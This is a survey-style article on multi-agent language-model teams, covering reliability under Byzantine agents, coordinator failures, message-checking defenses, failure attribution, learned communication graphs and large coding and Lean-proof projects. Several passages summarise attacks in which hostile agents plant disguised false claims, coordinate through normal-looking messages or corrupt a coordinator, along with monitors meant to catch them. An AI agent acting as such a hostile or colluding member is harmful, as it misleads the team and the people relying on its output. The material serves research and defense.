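*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of language-model agents far exceed this limit. In most of the networks tested, teams answering school mathematics questions maintained their performance with up to six malicious agents out of seven, even when those agents held critical positions.

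This result is consistent with the theory, because the classical limit applies to members that cannot check a claim themselves. An agent that can solve the question can check the claim, and it can reject six wrong answers if it trusts its own. With six malicious agents, the only honest agent left has no other honest agent to agree with, so the result mainly shows that a capable agent can stick to a correct answer under pressure.

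Agents do much worse when the task has no right answer. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had fully connected teams try to agree on a number, with no agent preferring one number to another. Across hundreds of simulations, the teams did not reliably agree even when every agent was honest. Larger groups did worse, and a few hostile (Byzantine) agents reduced success further. Most failures were stalls or time-outs, and the hostile agents seldom tricked the others into accepting a corrupted value. A hostile agent in a debating team may therefore do more damage by preventing a decision than by persuading the others to accept a wrong answer.

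Classical protocols don't transfer directly to language-model agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that they rely on deterministic behaviour that others can verify, while a language model may give different answers to the same question. These protocols also assume a fixed number of bad members, but a hostile message can turn more agents hostile as it spreads.

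Votes are weaker evidence when the voters influence one another. *SoK* (2026) describes two compromised agents that coordinate through messages that look normal, so their agreement adds no evidence. Honest agents can cause a similar problem. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn of conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors, and of weaknesses shared by agents because they run on similar models.

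Xie and colleagues also tested hostile messages on the six frameworks. A bare false claim rarely affected the finished work, but a claim disguised to fit the team's task usually did. On five of the frameworks, disguised claims succeeded in 77% to 100% of runs, depending on the task and the disguise. On the sixth, CrewAI, they succeeded in 32% to 52% of runs. CrewAI and LangGraph both used a star network, yet almost every disguised attack on LangGraph succeeded. Apparently, how a framework routes and approves messages can matter more than the network's shape.

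### What happens when the coordinator fails

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* measures the threat by how many of an agent's neighbours may be Byzantine. In a star, a worker's only neighbour is the coordinator, so if the coordinator is hostile, the worker has no honest source to compare it with. In a fully connected team of ten with one hostile agent, each of the others would still have eight honest neighbours.

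Reid and colleagues make a related argument about coordinators that are merely unreliable. Workers generally can't see the whole task, so they are unlikely to notice that the coordinator has divided it badly. Reid and colleagues infer this from the team's structure and don't test it by experiment.

Few studies directly test what happens when the coordinator is faulty. Huang and colleagues never introduced faults into the judge or the agent that delivered the final result, so their 5.5% loss does not measure the effect of a faulty coordinator. Xie and colleagues used the two star-shaped frameworks to compare errors planted in the coordinator with errors planted in a worker.

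| Framework | Error starts with the coordinator | Error starts with a worker |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% infected | 15.9% infected |
| LangGraph | 100% infected | 9.7% infected |

The difference is large, but part of it may be due to how often the faulty agent spoke. Each team had four agents, so if the figures are shares of agents, as elsewhere in the paper, a worker that repeated its own error in every run would be enough to produce a figure of 25%. In many runs, therefore, even the worker with the planted error can't have repeated it. In LangGraph, a worker acts only when the supervisor selects it, which may not always have happened. The test still shows that a corrupted coordinator can mislead an entire team. It is less clear how well the coordinator protects the team against a corrupted worker that does act.

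The mixed teams that Kim and colleagues tested on web research show what happens when a coordinator is weak but not corrupted.

| Models | All strong | Weak coordinator, strong workers | Strong coordinator, weak workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 23% | 18% |

Weakening the coordinator lowered performance by 13 or 14 points, nearly as much as weakening all three workers (15 or 19 points). The coordinator seems to matter more than any single worker, though less than the workers together. With Claude models, a weak coordinator lowered performance by only 1 point and weak workers by 6.

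Records of ordinary failures also point to the coordinator as a source of problems, but less clearly. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 851 records and found that problems with checking the final result were unusually common in centralised teams. All 165 centralised records came from one framework, Magentic, so its prompts may explain the pattern just as well as its structure does.

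None of these experiments stopped a coordinator partway through a task. The claim that a coordinator is a single point of failure has some experimental support when the coordinator is corrupted, but when it is lost the support is mostly theoretical, such as Malone's model of a company whose broker fails. The damage from losing a coordinator probably depends on where the team keeps its world state. A replacement can read the budget and bookings from a shared store and continue, but if they exist only in the old coordinator's context, it has to reconstruct them from the workers' messages.

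A designer can also limit what a bad coordinator can do. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes two systems that do this. In BlockAgents, a fixed leader makes proposals, but the other agents debate each one and a majority has to approve it. Trusted MultiLLMN rotates the leadership, so a hostile agent can't stay in charge. Both approaches add steps to the critical path, and a hostile leader can still waste a round with a bad proposal.

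### Stopping an error before it spreads

To reduce the harm from faulty agents, Huang and colleagues added an inspector agent that reads and corrects messages, and also told the other agents to challenge what they received. In the best case, the two measures together recovered 96.4% of the performance lost to a faulty agent.

Xie and colleagues instead placed a checking program between the agents, leaving the communication structure unchanged. The program splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It sends contradictory claims back for correction and can look up uncertain ones before passing them on. The table shows averages over three frameworks and three kinds of planted claim.

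| Protection | Error kept out of the final result | Error kept out and result usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Monitor that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Claim checking, fast setting | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim checking, strict setting | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

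The monitor kept the error out fairly well, but often by blocking so much that the team couldn't finish. The claim checker's strict setting used almost three times as many tokens as its fast setting, but raised the share of runs kept free of the error by only 5 percentage points.

Detecting an error achieved little unless the program also stopped it. When Xie and colleagues removed the blocking and correction steps, only 3.1% of runs stayed free of the planted error, compared with 2.2% without any protection. The checker could consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built, and the attackers didn't adapt to the checker. It might do worse on questions without a reliable reference, or against an attacker that knows how it works.

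Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. When they intervened at the second, fourth or sixth step, an average of 1.0, 2.9 or 3.9 rounds, respectively, already contained the error. But these averages count rounds contaminated before the correction, so they would rise with later intervention even if every correction worked immediately. A better test would measure how often corrections succeed at each step.

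### Finding the responsible agent

When a team fails, its designer needs to know which agent to repair. Working this out is called failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure. Step accuracy is how often a method finds that step, and agent accuracy is how often it identifies the right agent. If the day-two planner made its mistake in its first message and a method picks its third, the method has identified the right agent but the wrong step.

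*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues of methods for identifying which agent caused a failure and at which step. Using records from 127 agent systems, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than chance.

Diagnosis has since improved. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 71.2% agent accuracy and 55.2% step accuracy on the part of a benchmark with algorithm-generated teams. Its method gives the diagnosing agent a graph of which steps influenced which, and lets it choose what to examine. Step accuracy was 46.4% when the agent had the raw record instead, so the graph and the ability to explore it account for only 8.8 points. The rest of the improvement on the 2025 figure may come from better models or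 from differences between the test sets. The method placed 84% of failures within three steps of the correct step, which may be close enough for a person to find the mistake.

Some failures can reasonably be attributed to more than one agent. Suppose the coordinator doesn't tell the day-two planner that the traveller uses a wheelchair, and the planner books a guesthouse with stairs without asking about access. A designer could reasonably fix either agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for accepting only one answer in such cases, and instead collects judgements and reasoning from several annotators. Some answers marked wrong on the earlier benchmarks may therefore be defensible.

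Knowing a team's communication structure can help diagnose its failures. In one record that Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe, a reviewer asked for tests of interrupted file transfers. The tester instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the next review accepted them. Each message made sense as a reply to the one before. All the agents shared a message pool, so the tester had access to the reviewer's request, and someone who knows this can rule out a lost message as the cause.

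Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave a model the team's structure and the failures that usually occur in such teams, then asked it to identify what had gone wrong. A small model's average F1 score over 14 types of failure rose from 0.173 to 0.350, and a larger model's rose from 0.372 to 0.399. Each structure in this test came from a single framework, so the small model may have gained mostly from learning that framework's typical failures. On records from other systems with planted faults, the small model's score rose only from 0.304 to 0.321.

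## Can a system choose its own structure?

When an agent keeps failing, its designer can rewrite its prompt, but sometimes the agent works well enough and the structure doesn't suit the task. If the user of the trip team only wants to know whether a museum opens on Mondays, one agent can answer, and a debate among four would waste tokens. If the user changes the hotel on day two, the planners for days two and three need to exchange messages, and if the user cuts the budget, all four agents do. No single structure suits all these requests, and none did best on every benchmark that Kim and colleagues tested.

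A designer can't simply try every graph. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1) possible one-way channels, each either present or absent, so there are 64 possible graphs for three agents, 4,096 for four and over a million for five. Yang and colleagues add that the only way to judge a graph is to run the whole team on a task, so every trial costs money.

### Removing, generating and changing channels

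GPTSwarm was an early attempt to automate the search. *QueenBee* (2026) describes GPTSwarm as optimising the agents' prompts together with the channels between them. Later methods take three main approaches.

*Pruning* starts from an existing graph and removes channels that contribute little. AgentPrune does this to save tokens. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests different amounts of pruning. Removing 25% of the channels and 20% of the agents cut token use by 25% and raised average accuracy from 89.6% to 90.7%. Removing 40% of the agents instead cut token use by 43%, but accuracy fell to 88.7%. The lighter setting was the best of several, so its small gain in accuracy may be luck.

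*Generating* a graph means designing one for each task before the agents start. G-Designer does this with a graph neural network, which processes points and the lines between them. *GoAgent* (2026) builds its graphs from whole groups of agents and used 17% fewer tokens than the best earlier method. But if a planner discovers halfway through that its choice of guesthouse affects day three, it can't open a new channel, because the graph was fixed at the start.

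*Changing channels during the work* avoids this problem. DyLAN has a language model rank the agents as the work proceeds and keeps only the best. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a version that keeps two out of four. Agent Q-Mix goes further and lets each agent choose its channels in every round.

### How Agent Q-Mix works

*Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses teams of three agents, such as two that solve a mathematics problem and one that looks for errors. A final agent reads all their outputs and writes the answer. The team works for three rounds on mathematics problems and two on programming or multiple-choice questions.

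A small neural network, separate from the language model, chooses the channels. For each agent, it receives a description of the task, the agent's identity, its communication history and the tokens used so far. It combines these with the same information from the agents connected to that agent in the current graph, and with a memory of earlier rounds. It then scores six actions, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one.

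| Action | Channels it creates | What the planner for day two might do |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | None going out | Finish its own day |
| Broadcast | To every other agent | Announce the price of the guesthouse |
| Query | To one chosen agent | Ask whether day three can start in the mountains |
| Collect | From every other agent | Gather all the prices before revising its plan |
| Verify | To the next agent | Pass on its plan for checking |
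| Debate | Both ways with one agent | Agree on a hotel with the planner for day three |

A program turns the three choices into the graph for that round. The team is fully connected if every agent broadcasts and independent if every agent works alone.

The team receives a single reward at the end, so training has to work out which choices helped. A second network, the mixer, does this by combining the agents' scores into a team score. In simplified form,

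team score = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + w₃Q₃ + b

where each *Q* is an agent's score for its chosen action. The mixer sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* from the observations of all the agents and a summary of the graph. The real formula has an extra layer, but in both versions the weights can't be negative, so a higher score for one agent never lowers the team score.

Suppose a mixer computes the team score by adding two agents' scores with weights of 2 and 1. Agent A scores broadcasting at 0.5 and working alone at 0.3, while agent B scores them at 0.2 and 0.4. The team score is highest, at 1.4, when A broadcasts and B works alone. Each agent would pick that same action from its own scores, so the team no longer needs the mixer after training.

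This convenience limits the mixer, which can't represent a case where A's broadcast helps only if B stays silent, because A's best action can't depend on what B does in the same round. Training can still produce a fixed pattern in which A broadcasts and B doesn't, since the network can distinguish the agents.

The reward counts accuracy and tokens:

reward = 1.25 × accuracy − 0.10 × min(tokens ÷ 10,000, 1)

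These are the weights for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A correct answer that uses 5,000 tokens scores 1.20. Using another 5,000 lowers the score by 0.05, which is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 4 percentage points. Tokens beyond 10,000 add no further penalty.

The mixer and the reward are therefore centralised, but they are used only during training. Even without them, the system isn't fully decentralised, because a program assembles the graph, the small network may use information from other agents, and the final agent reads everything.

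### What Agent Q-Mix achieved

The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of programming, reasoning and mathematics problems. AutoGen and Microsoft Agent Framework are general-purpose agent frameworks.

| System | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 48.7% | 52.7% |
| Debate | 55.5% | 54.0% |
| GPTSwarm | 59.2% | 58.4% |
| G-Designer | 60.1% | 58.8% |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 64.7% | 64.9% |
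| AutoGen | 68.6% | 63.4% |
| Agent Q-Mix | 72.7% | 66.9% |

Agent Q-Mix scored 4.1 points higher than the best rival with one model and 2.0 points higher with the other. Three of the seven problem sets have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score on those sets by 3.3 points.

The token savings are larger. On 70 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, Agent Q-Mix used 112,000 tokens in total, while most other teams used between 471,000 and 2.71 million. The agents mostly broadcast on mathematics and often worked alone on programming problems that the model could already solve.

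To test robustness, Jiang and colleagues replaced one of the three agents with an adversarial agent that deliberately gave wrong answers. Their system's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by 2.9 points, compared with 8.6 for debate and 10.0 for both GPTSwarm and AutoGen. These drops correspond to two, six and seven questions. The adversarial agent had fewer outgoing channels than in runs without an attack, and the other two agents communicated more with each other, which may explain the smaller loss. However, the final agent still received the adversarial agent's answer along with two honest ones, so the final step may account for part of the protection.

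These comparisons don't isolate the effect of choosing channels. The other systems differ from Agent Q-Mix in more than their graphs, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test the same three agents with a fixed graph.

In *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran Agent Q-Mix while developing a rival method, ACTS. Their single agent did far better on some of the same contests, although it also ran on GPT-OSS-120B.

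| Problems | Single agent, Jiang and colleagues | Agent Q-Mix, Jiang and colleagues | Single agent, Li and colleagues | Agent Q-Mix, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 63.3% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2026 | 20.0% | 60.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% | 66.7% |
| Beyond-AIME | 18.0% | 42.0% | 16.0% | 36.0% |

On AIME 2026, the advantage over a single agent shrinks from 40 points to about 3, which is one problem. The gap between the two single-agent scores is larger than most differences between structures, and a different prompt or limit on reasoning might explain it.

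With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Agent Q-Mix averaged 63.2% over nine test sets. GTD, which generates its graph in advance, averaged 63.0%, so choosing channels during the work gained almost nothing with this model. On the hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Agent Q-Mix did slightly worse than a single agent with both models, while using almost twice as many tokens.

ACTS provides a better test of learned channels. It takes the agents' roles into account and can choose several partners at once. When Li and colleagues gave each agent fixed partners instead, average accuracy fell from 75.0% to 72.5% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 69.4% to 66.1% with DeepSeek, and the teams used at least a third more tokens. Choosing partners well seems to raise accuracy by about three points on short questions.

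### A shared bus instead of fixed channels

BusMA, Peng and colleagues' system in which a chair reads an ordered history of messages, needs no training to adapt its communication. Any agent can contact any other by naming it, so the language model itself picks the recipient. Agents label each message as a discussion, a challenge, guidance or a request for an explanation. The bus places the message in the recipient's queue, and the sender pauses until another agent contacts it. The chair starts the job and submits the answer, but it has no tools and doesn't divide up the work in advance.

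With Gemini 2.5 Flash, BusMA averaged 76.3% on twelve sets of questions. The best rival framework averaged 73.8%, and a single agent with the same tools averaged 70.5%. The gains over a single agent were largest on tasks where another agent could check intermediate steps, and reached 18.5 points on an arithmetic puzzle. On one set of visual puzzles, BusMA did 3 points worse.

Peng and colleagues also replaced the chair with a manager that assigned tasks, and stopped workers from messaging one another. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 7.0 points on the three sets they tested. This seems to be only weak evidence for direct channels between workers, because the manager also had a different prompt and the tasks typically involved only two or three agents.

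In the run described in most detail, the chair and a coding agent exchanged twelve messages about a geometry problem, and no third agent took part. A star also lets the chair exchange messages with each worker, so direct messages between workers can't explain the result. The two agents corrected an early mistake and reached the right formula for the probability that a random triangle contains a polygon's centre. They then added a false exception for a polygon that is itself a triangle, where the formula correctly gives 1 but their final answer gave 0.

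The most demanding test was GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require browsing, reading files and running code. BusMA solved 48.5%, seven questions more than OpenDeepResearch, a system with a manager, which solved 44.2%. The best single model scored 28.2%, but it had only one call with access to tools, so an agent working in a loop would be a fairer comparison.

### Can they beat a simple vote?

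Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared their teams with a majority vote among separate answers from one model. An Agent Q-Mix team can make up to ten model calls on a mathematics problem, so a vote among ten answers would be a natural baseline.

Jwalapuram and colleagues ran such a comparison for six other automatic methods, using a vote among five answers. The table gives the GPT-5 results for DyLAN and for MaAS, which selects a sequence of operations for each question.

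| Task | One answer | Vote among five | DyLAN | MaAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 87.1% | 87.4% | 82.3% | 87.0% |
| Mathematics (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29.9% | 33.9% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Lite) | 43.9% | 57.1% | 56.0% | 32.7% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 83.3% | 83.9% | 76.2% | 81.6% |
| Investment puzzles (SMFR) | 48.5% | 57.0% | 61.3% | 54.5% |
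| Total cost | $215 | $994 | $1,616 | $1,275 |

The vote did best on three of the five tasks and cost less overall than either method. The comparison slightly favored the vote, because Jwalapuram and colleagues report the best score they observed for it. ADAS, which has a model write and test new team designs, did worse. On the science questions it cost $832, 18 times as much as the vote, and scored two points lower.

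These methods may have gained so little partly because agents that already agree have little use for better communication channels. In the records, DyLAN's agents agreed unanimously and at once in over 90% of cases with GPT-5, compared with about 70% with the older GPT-4o, so the benefit may shrink further as models improve. AFlow, another method that searches for designs, often settled on asking the same question three times and combining the answers, which is close to a vote.

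A good structure can still help a great deal. Jwalapuram and colleagues designed a team by hand for the investment puzzles, with separate agents to extract prices and calculate profits for each investor. It scored 96.5% with GPT-5 and cost only 16% more than the vote. Ordinary code directed the agents and picked the winning investor, so the gain doesn't come from the communication graph alone. But the automatic methods had the same puzzles and scored far lower.

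None of these tests included Agent Q-Mix, and its own tests didn't give each system the same number of tokens. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, Li and colleagues found that Agent Q-Mix with GPT-OSS-120B scored 40%, compared with 20% for a single agent, but used 1.5 times as many tokens. They didn't try giving the single agent the extra tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents do better than multi-agent systems on this kind of question when both have the same number of thinking tokens. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) cites several studies in which one long chain of reasoning matched or beat debate on an equal budget.

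The theoretical argument is that a message can't contain more information about the source text than the text itself does. This isn't conclusive, because a single agent may still use a long text badly.

There is also little evidence from long tasks that use tools. Tests of Agent Q-Mix have covered only exam questions and short programs, using inexpensive models. SWE-bench Lite is closer to real work, but the vote beat both DyLAN and MaAS there. On BrowseComp-Plus, MaAS averaged 1.4 calls per question, so its searches were short.

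### Training cost and latency

Jiang and colleagues trained Agent Q-Mix on 15 problems in each of three domains, which took 30 to 60 minutes per domain on one ordinary processor. Most of that effort went into calls to the language model, but they don't report how many tokens those calls used. The training problems resembled the test problems, so a team with a different kind of work might need new training. For mathematics, the training problems came from the 2024 edition of a contest whose 2025 and 2026 editions were among the tests.

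None of the papers on Agent Q-Mix, ACTS and BusMA reports latency. BusMA ran only one agent at a time, so its tests can't show any benefit from parallel work. In Agent Q-Mix, an agent that reads another's output from the same round has to wait for it. If each of the three agents reads the one before, three rounds and the final answer take ten calls in sequence, compared with four if they all work in parallel. Agent Q-Mix's reward treats both cases alike if they use the same number of tokens. The training in *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems*, by contrast, penalises time on the critical path.

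## What do builders of large agent teams use?

People who build large agent teams usually choose the communication structure themselves. Researchers have mostly tested automatic design on short questions and small teams. Lattimer and colleagues say that builders often start from experience and shared rules of thumb, then adjust the design by hand between runs. They cite a study by Cadet and others and a post by Wilson Lin of the software company Cursor. They add that published studies cover only a small part of the possible designs and often use static, artificial tasks. Builders' own accounts fill some of that gap by describing jobs that took days and teams of up to 1,000 agents.

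### A lead agent with parallel researchers

*How we built our multi-agent research system*, which Anthropic published on 13 June 2025, describes a research assistant organized as a star. A lead agent plans the search, usually sends out three to five workers at once, and writes the answer from what they find. The workers only read, so none can change anything another depends on.

According to ZenML's summary of the system, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. A single agent typically uses about 4 times as many, so the team used almost four times as many tokens as one agent would. ZenML adds that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, which suggests that much of the gain came from using more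 tokens. A single agent with four times its usual tokens would have been a fairer comparison.

Running the workers in parallel, and letting each use several tools at once, cut the time to answer complex questions by up to 90%. The lead still waits for every worker to finish, so one slow worker delays the answer.

Anthropic had to stop early versions from launching far too many workers, but some problems appeared only after release. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that users complained that the agents missed information that was easy to find. Anthropic's developers couldn't tell whether the agents had written poor queries, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools, so they needed a record of what each agent had done. Updating the software was also awkward, because a new version could reach agents halfway through a job.

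### Cognition's objection

In the same month, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to a summary titled *Cognition / Devin*, the post's first principle is to share an agent's full history, not just individual messages. A worker that receives only a description of its subtask doesn't know what other agents have already decided. The second is that every action involves unstated decisions, and results suffer when those decisions conflict.

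In Yan's example, a team has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. The worker making the background misunderstands its subtask and draws scenery in the style of Super Mario, while another makes a bird that doesn't move like the one in the game. Floyd points out in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart* that the team still fails when both workers are shown the original request, because neither can see which visual style the other has picked.

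Yan therefore recommends a single agent that works through the job in order, with a separate model to compress the history if it grows too long. Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, replies that an agent with a compressing model is already a team of two. Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents* compares dismissing teams with dismissing multi-core processors in 2005, although Cosine has a commercial interest in the question because it sells a rival coding product.

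LangChain, a company that makes agent software, gave a more useful reply. According to Plushcap's summary, it argued that agents can read in parallel more easily than they can write in parallel. If two research agents read the same web page, they waste some tokens, but incompatible choices by two programming agents damage the product. This would explain why Anthropic, which was building a research tool, and Cognition, which was building a programming tool, reached opposite conclusions.

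Cognition has since moved in the same direction. eChai Ventures' *Should I build one agent or a team of agents working together?* reports that Cognition's 2026 follow-up allows extra agents to research or review, as long as only one agent writes. The revised rule limits which agents can change the world state instead of how many agents there are, so it applies the single-writer rule from the budget example to a whole program.

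### Coding teams with many writers

Several large projects have broken that rule. Lin's January 2026 post describes how Cursor ran hundreds of coding agents on one project. Cursor's first design gave all the agents equal status. They coordinated through a shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

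Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them got through about as much work as two or three. Cursor replaced the lock with version checks, which were more reliable. But without a hierarchy, the agents still made small, safe changes and avoided the hard parts of the job, so the code kept changing with little progress.

Cursor then replaced the flat design with one that has planners and workers. Planners study the code and create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Each worker finishes its task and sends the changes to the shared repository, without coordinating with other workers. A judge agent decides after each cycle whether to continue. In about a week, a team organised this way wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Cursor also tried an integrator agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but found it created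 more bottlenecks than it removed.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, describes how 16 agents without a planner wrote Anthropic's C compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. They wrote 100,000 lines from scratch over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler can build Linux 6.9 for three processor families.

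Each agent chose its own next job and merged its changes with the others' through Git, which tracks versions of files. According to the summary *Parallel Claude Agents Build Linux-Compiling C Compiler*, the agents specialised without being told to. Some fixed bugs, while others removed duplicate code, improved performance or updated the documentation. The agents constantly affected one another because each built on code that the others had changed, even though a communication graph of the team would have 16 points and no lines, like that of an independent team.

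The arrangement stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which was one enormous task. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then compiled a random selection of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new one. If the resulting system failed, the fault had to lie in the files the new compiler had handled. This divided the task, so different agents could look for bugs in different files without any change to the team's structure.

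Futurum Group's *Truth or Dare* lists several weaknesses in the finished compiler: inefficient output, an incomplete assembler and linker, continued reliance on GCC for some steps, and new features that kept breaking old ones.

It isn't obvious why 16 equal agents made progress here when Cursor's twenty stalled. The two teams ran on different models and software, and either difference alone could explain it. Another likely reason is that Carlini's agents had a large set of tests. They could use the test results to work out what to do next and when they were done, which left less for a planner to decide.

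A later experiment at Anthropic supports Cursor's experience. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on several swarms that each spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The agents had their own virtual machines and shared a forum and a repository. The experimenters varied the model, the number of agents and the instructions, which told some swarms only to form teams and assigned roles to others. Agents cooperated well when they could treat one another as tools, but struggled as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy.

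### Proofs written by dozens or hundreds of agents

The largest teams have worked on mathematics, mainly by formalising known proofs. This means rewriting them in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A formal proof needs far more detail than a printed one, but the work can be split into thousands of small theorems. Once agents have fixed the exact statement of a theorem, one of them can prove it while others use it as if it were already proved.

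In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents had worked on it for 11 days, writing about 6 billion tokens and 13 million lines of Lean. Their first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively.

The project succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can split a hard statement into smaller ones and prove that they imply it. Other agents ask the platform which unproved pieces are ready to work on. When an agent proves the last piece, the platform marks the larger statement as proved, which may complete a still larger one above it. Each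 proof has its own file, so agents don't edit the same text.

The agents also handed work to one another and objected to one another's claims. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* quotes an agent that had received a step from another agent at noon with an estimate of "weeks". It finished the step in 2 hours and 16 minutes, mainly because one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part.

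Even a central record didn't keep every agent up to date. Three minutes after the platform had marked the final theorem as proved, one agent still listed it as open because of an earlier query. The agent checked again before drawing any conclusion, which is easy when the record is in one place.

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) then repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and without Prove2Me. Each agent had its own virtual machine and Git branch, and all of them shared a database where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. Martin and colleagues chose a database partly because it can handle 1,000 agents writing at once. They arranged the agents in a star, which they call a hierarchy, by telling one agent to lead and divide the job and the other 999 to expect work from it.

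Regular reports from 999 helpers would quickly fill the lead's context. With the database, the lead can look up only the stuck tasks, and helpers can find one another's results without asking the lead.

Hardware limited team size before communication did, at about 100 agents on one machine. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

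The 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time. They wrote a third as many tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long. But they used a newer model and started much further ahead. Martin and colleagues gave them the final theorem and 59 milestones to prove, along with the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved.

Neither account says what its proof cost, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, the output would cost about $240,000 for the first proof and $80,000 for the second. The full cost would be higher because the tokens that agents read are also billed. Carlini's agents read about 14 tokens for each one they wrote.

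Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

Axiom's agents started from a blueprint that places each theorem under a milestone. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, shows the blueprint and credits 31 people. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), counts 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. The blueprint and the staff therefore seem to have replaced much of what a coordinator agent does in other teams, such as setting the order and direction of the job.

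A team led from Tsinghua University had already formalised part of the same classification with a system named FormaTheoria. Han (韩, 2026) explains in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that, to avoid conflicts, its agents carry out independent tasks in parallel but make changes that could affect the whole proof one at a time. This made the work 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence.

The proof contained 30,298 statements, and its longest chain of dependencies had 458 layers. If every statement took equally long, an unlimited number of agents could work up to 66 times as fast as one, which is much more than the actual speedup. The one-at-a-time rule, uneven tasks and a limited number of agents may each account for part of the difference.

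### What a proof checker can decide

A team of agents writing a research report has to settle disagreements by argument, by vote or by a coordinator's decision. A team writing a proof in Lean can settle them by running the proof through Lean's checker, which accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before, regardless of which agent wrote it or how many others agree. A confused or dishonest agent can waste the team's time but can't get an invalid proof accepted. The agents therefore have much less authority over the world state.

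Lean doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving. If an agent splits a theorem into three pieces and one of them is false, other agents could spend days trying to prove it, so agents in the first Fermat project usually reviewed a statement before anyone worked on it. The reviews weren't always right. On the last morning, one agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before any agent had started on a proof, by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

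Prove2Me's use of Lean left another gap. The platform checked each theorem separately, assuming that the smaller statements it relied on were true. This let the agents work in parallel, but in principle two theorems could rely on each other and both be marked "proved" although neither had been established. After the run, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source, checked that no dependencies were circular, and built the whole proof as one project. Two outside checking programs then accepted the proof, and one also confirmed that the final statement was the intended theorem.

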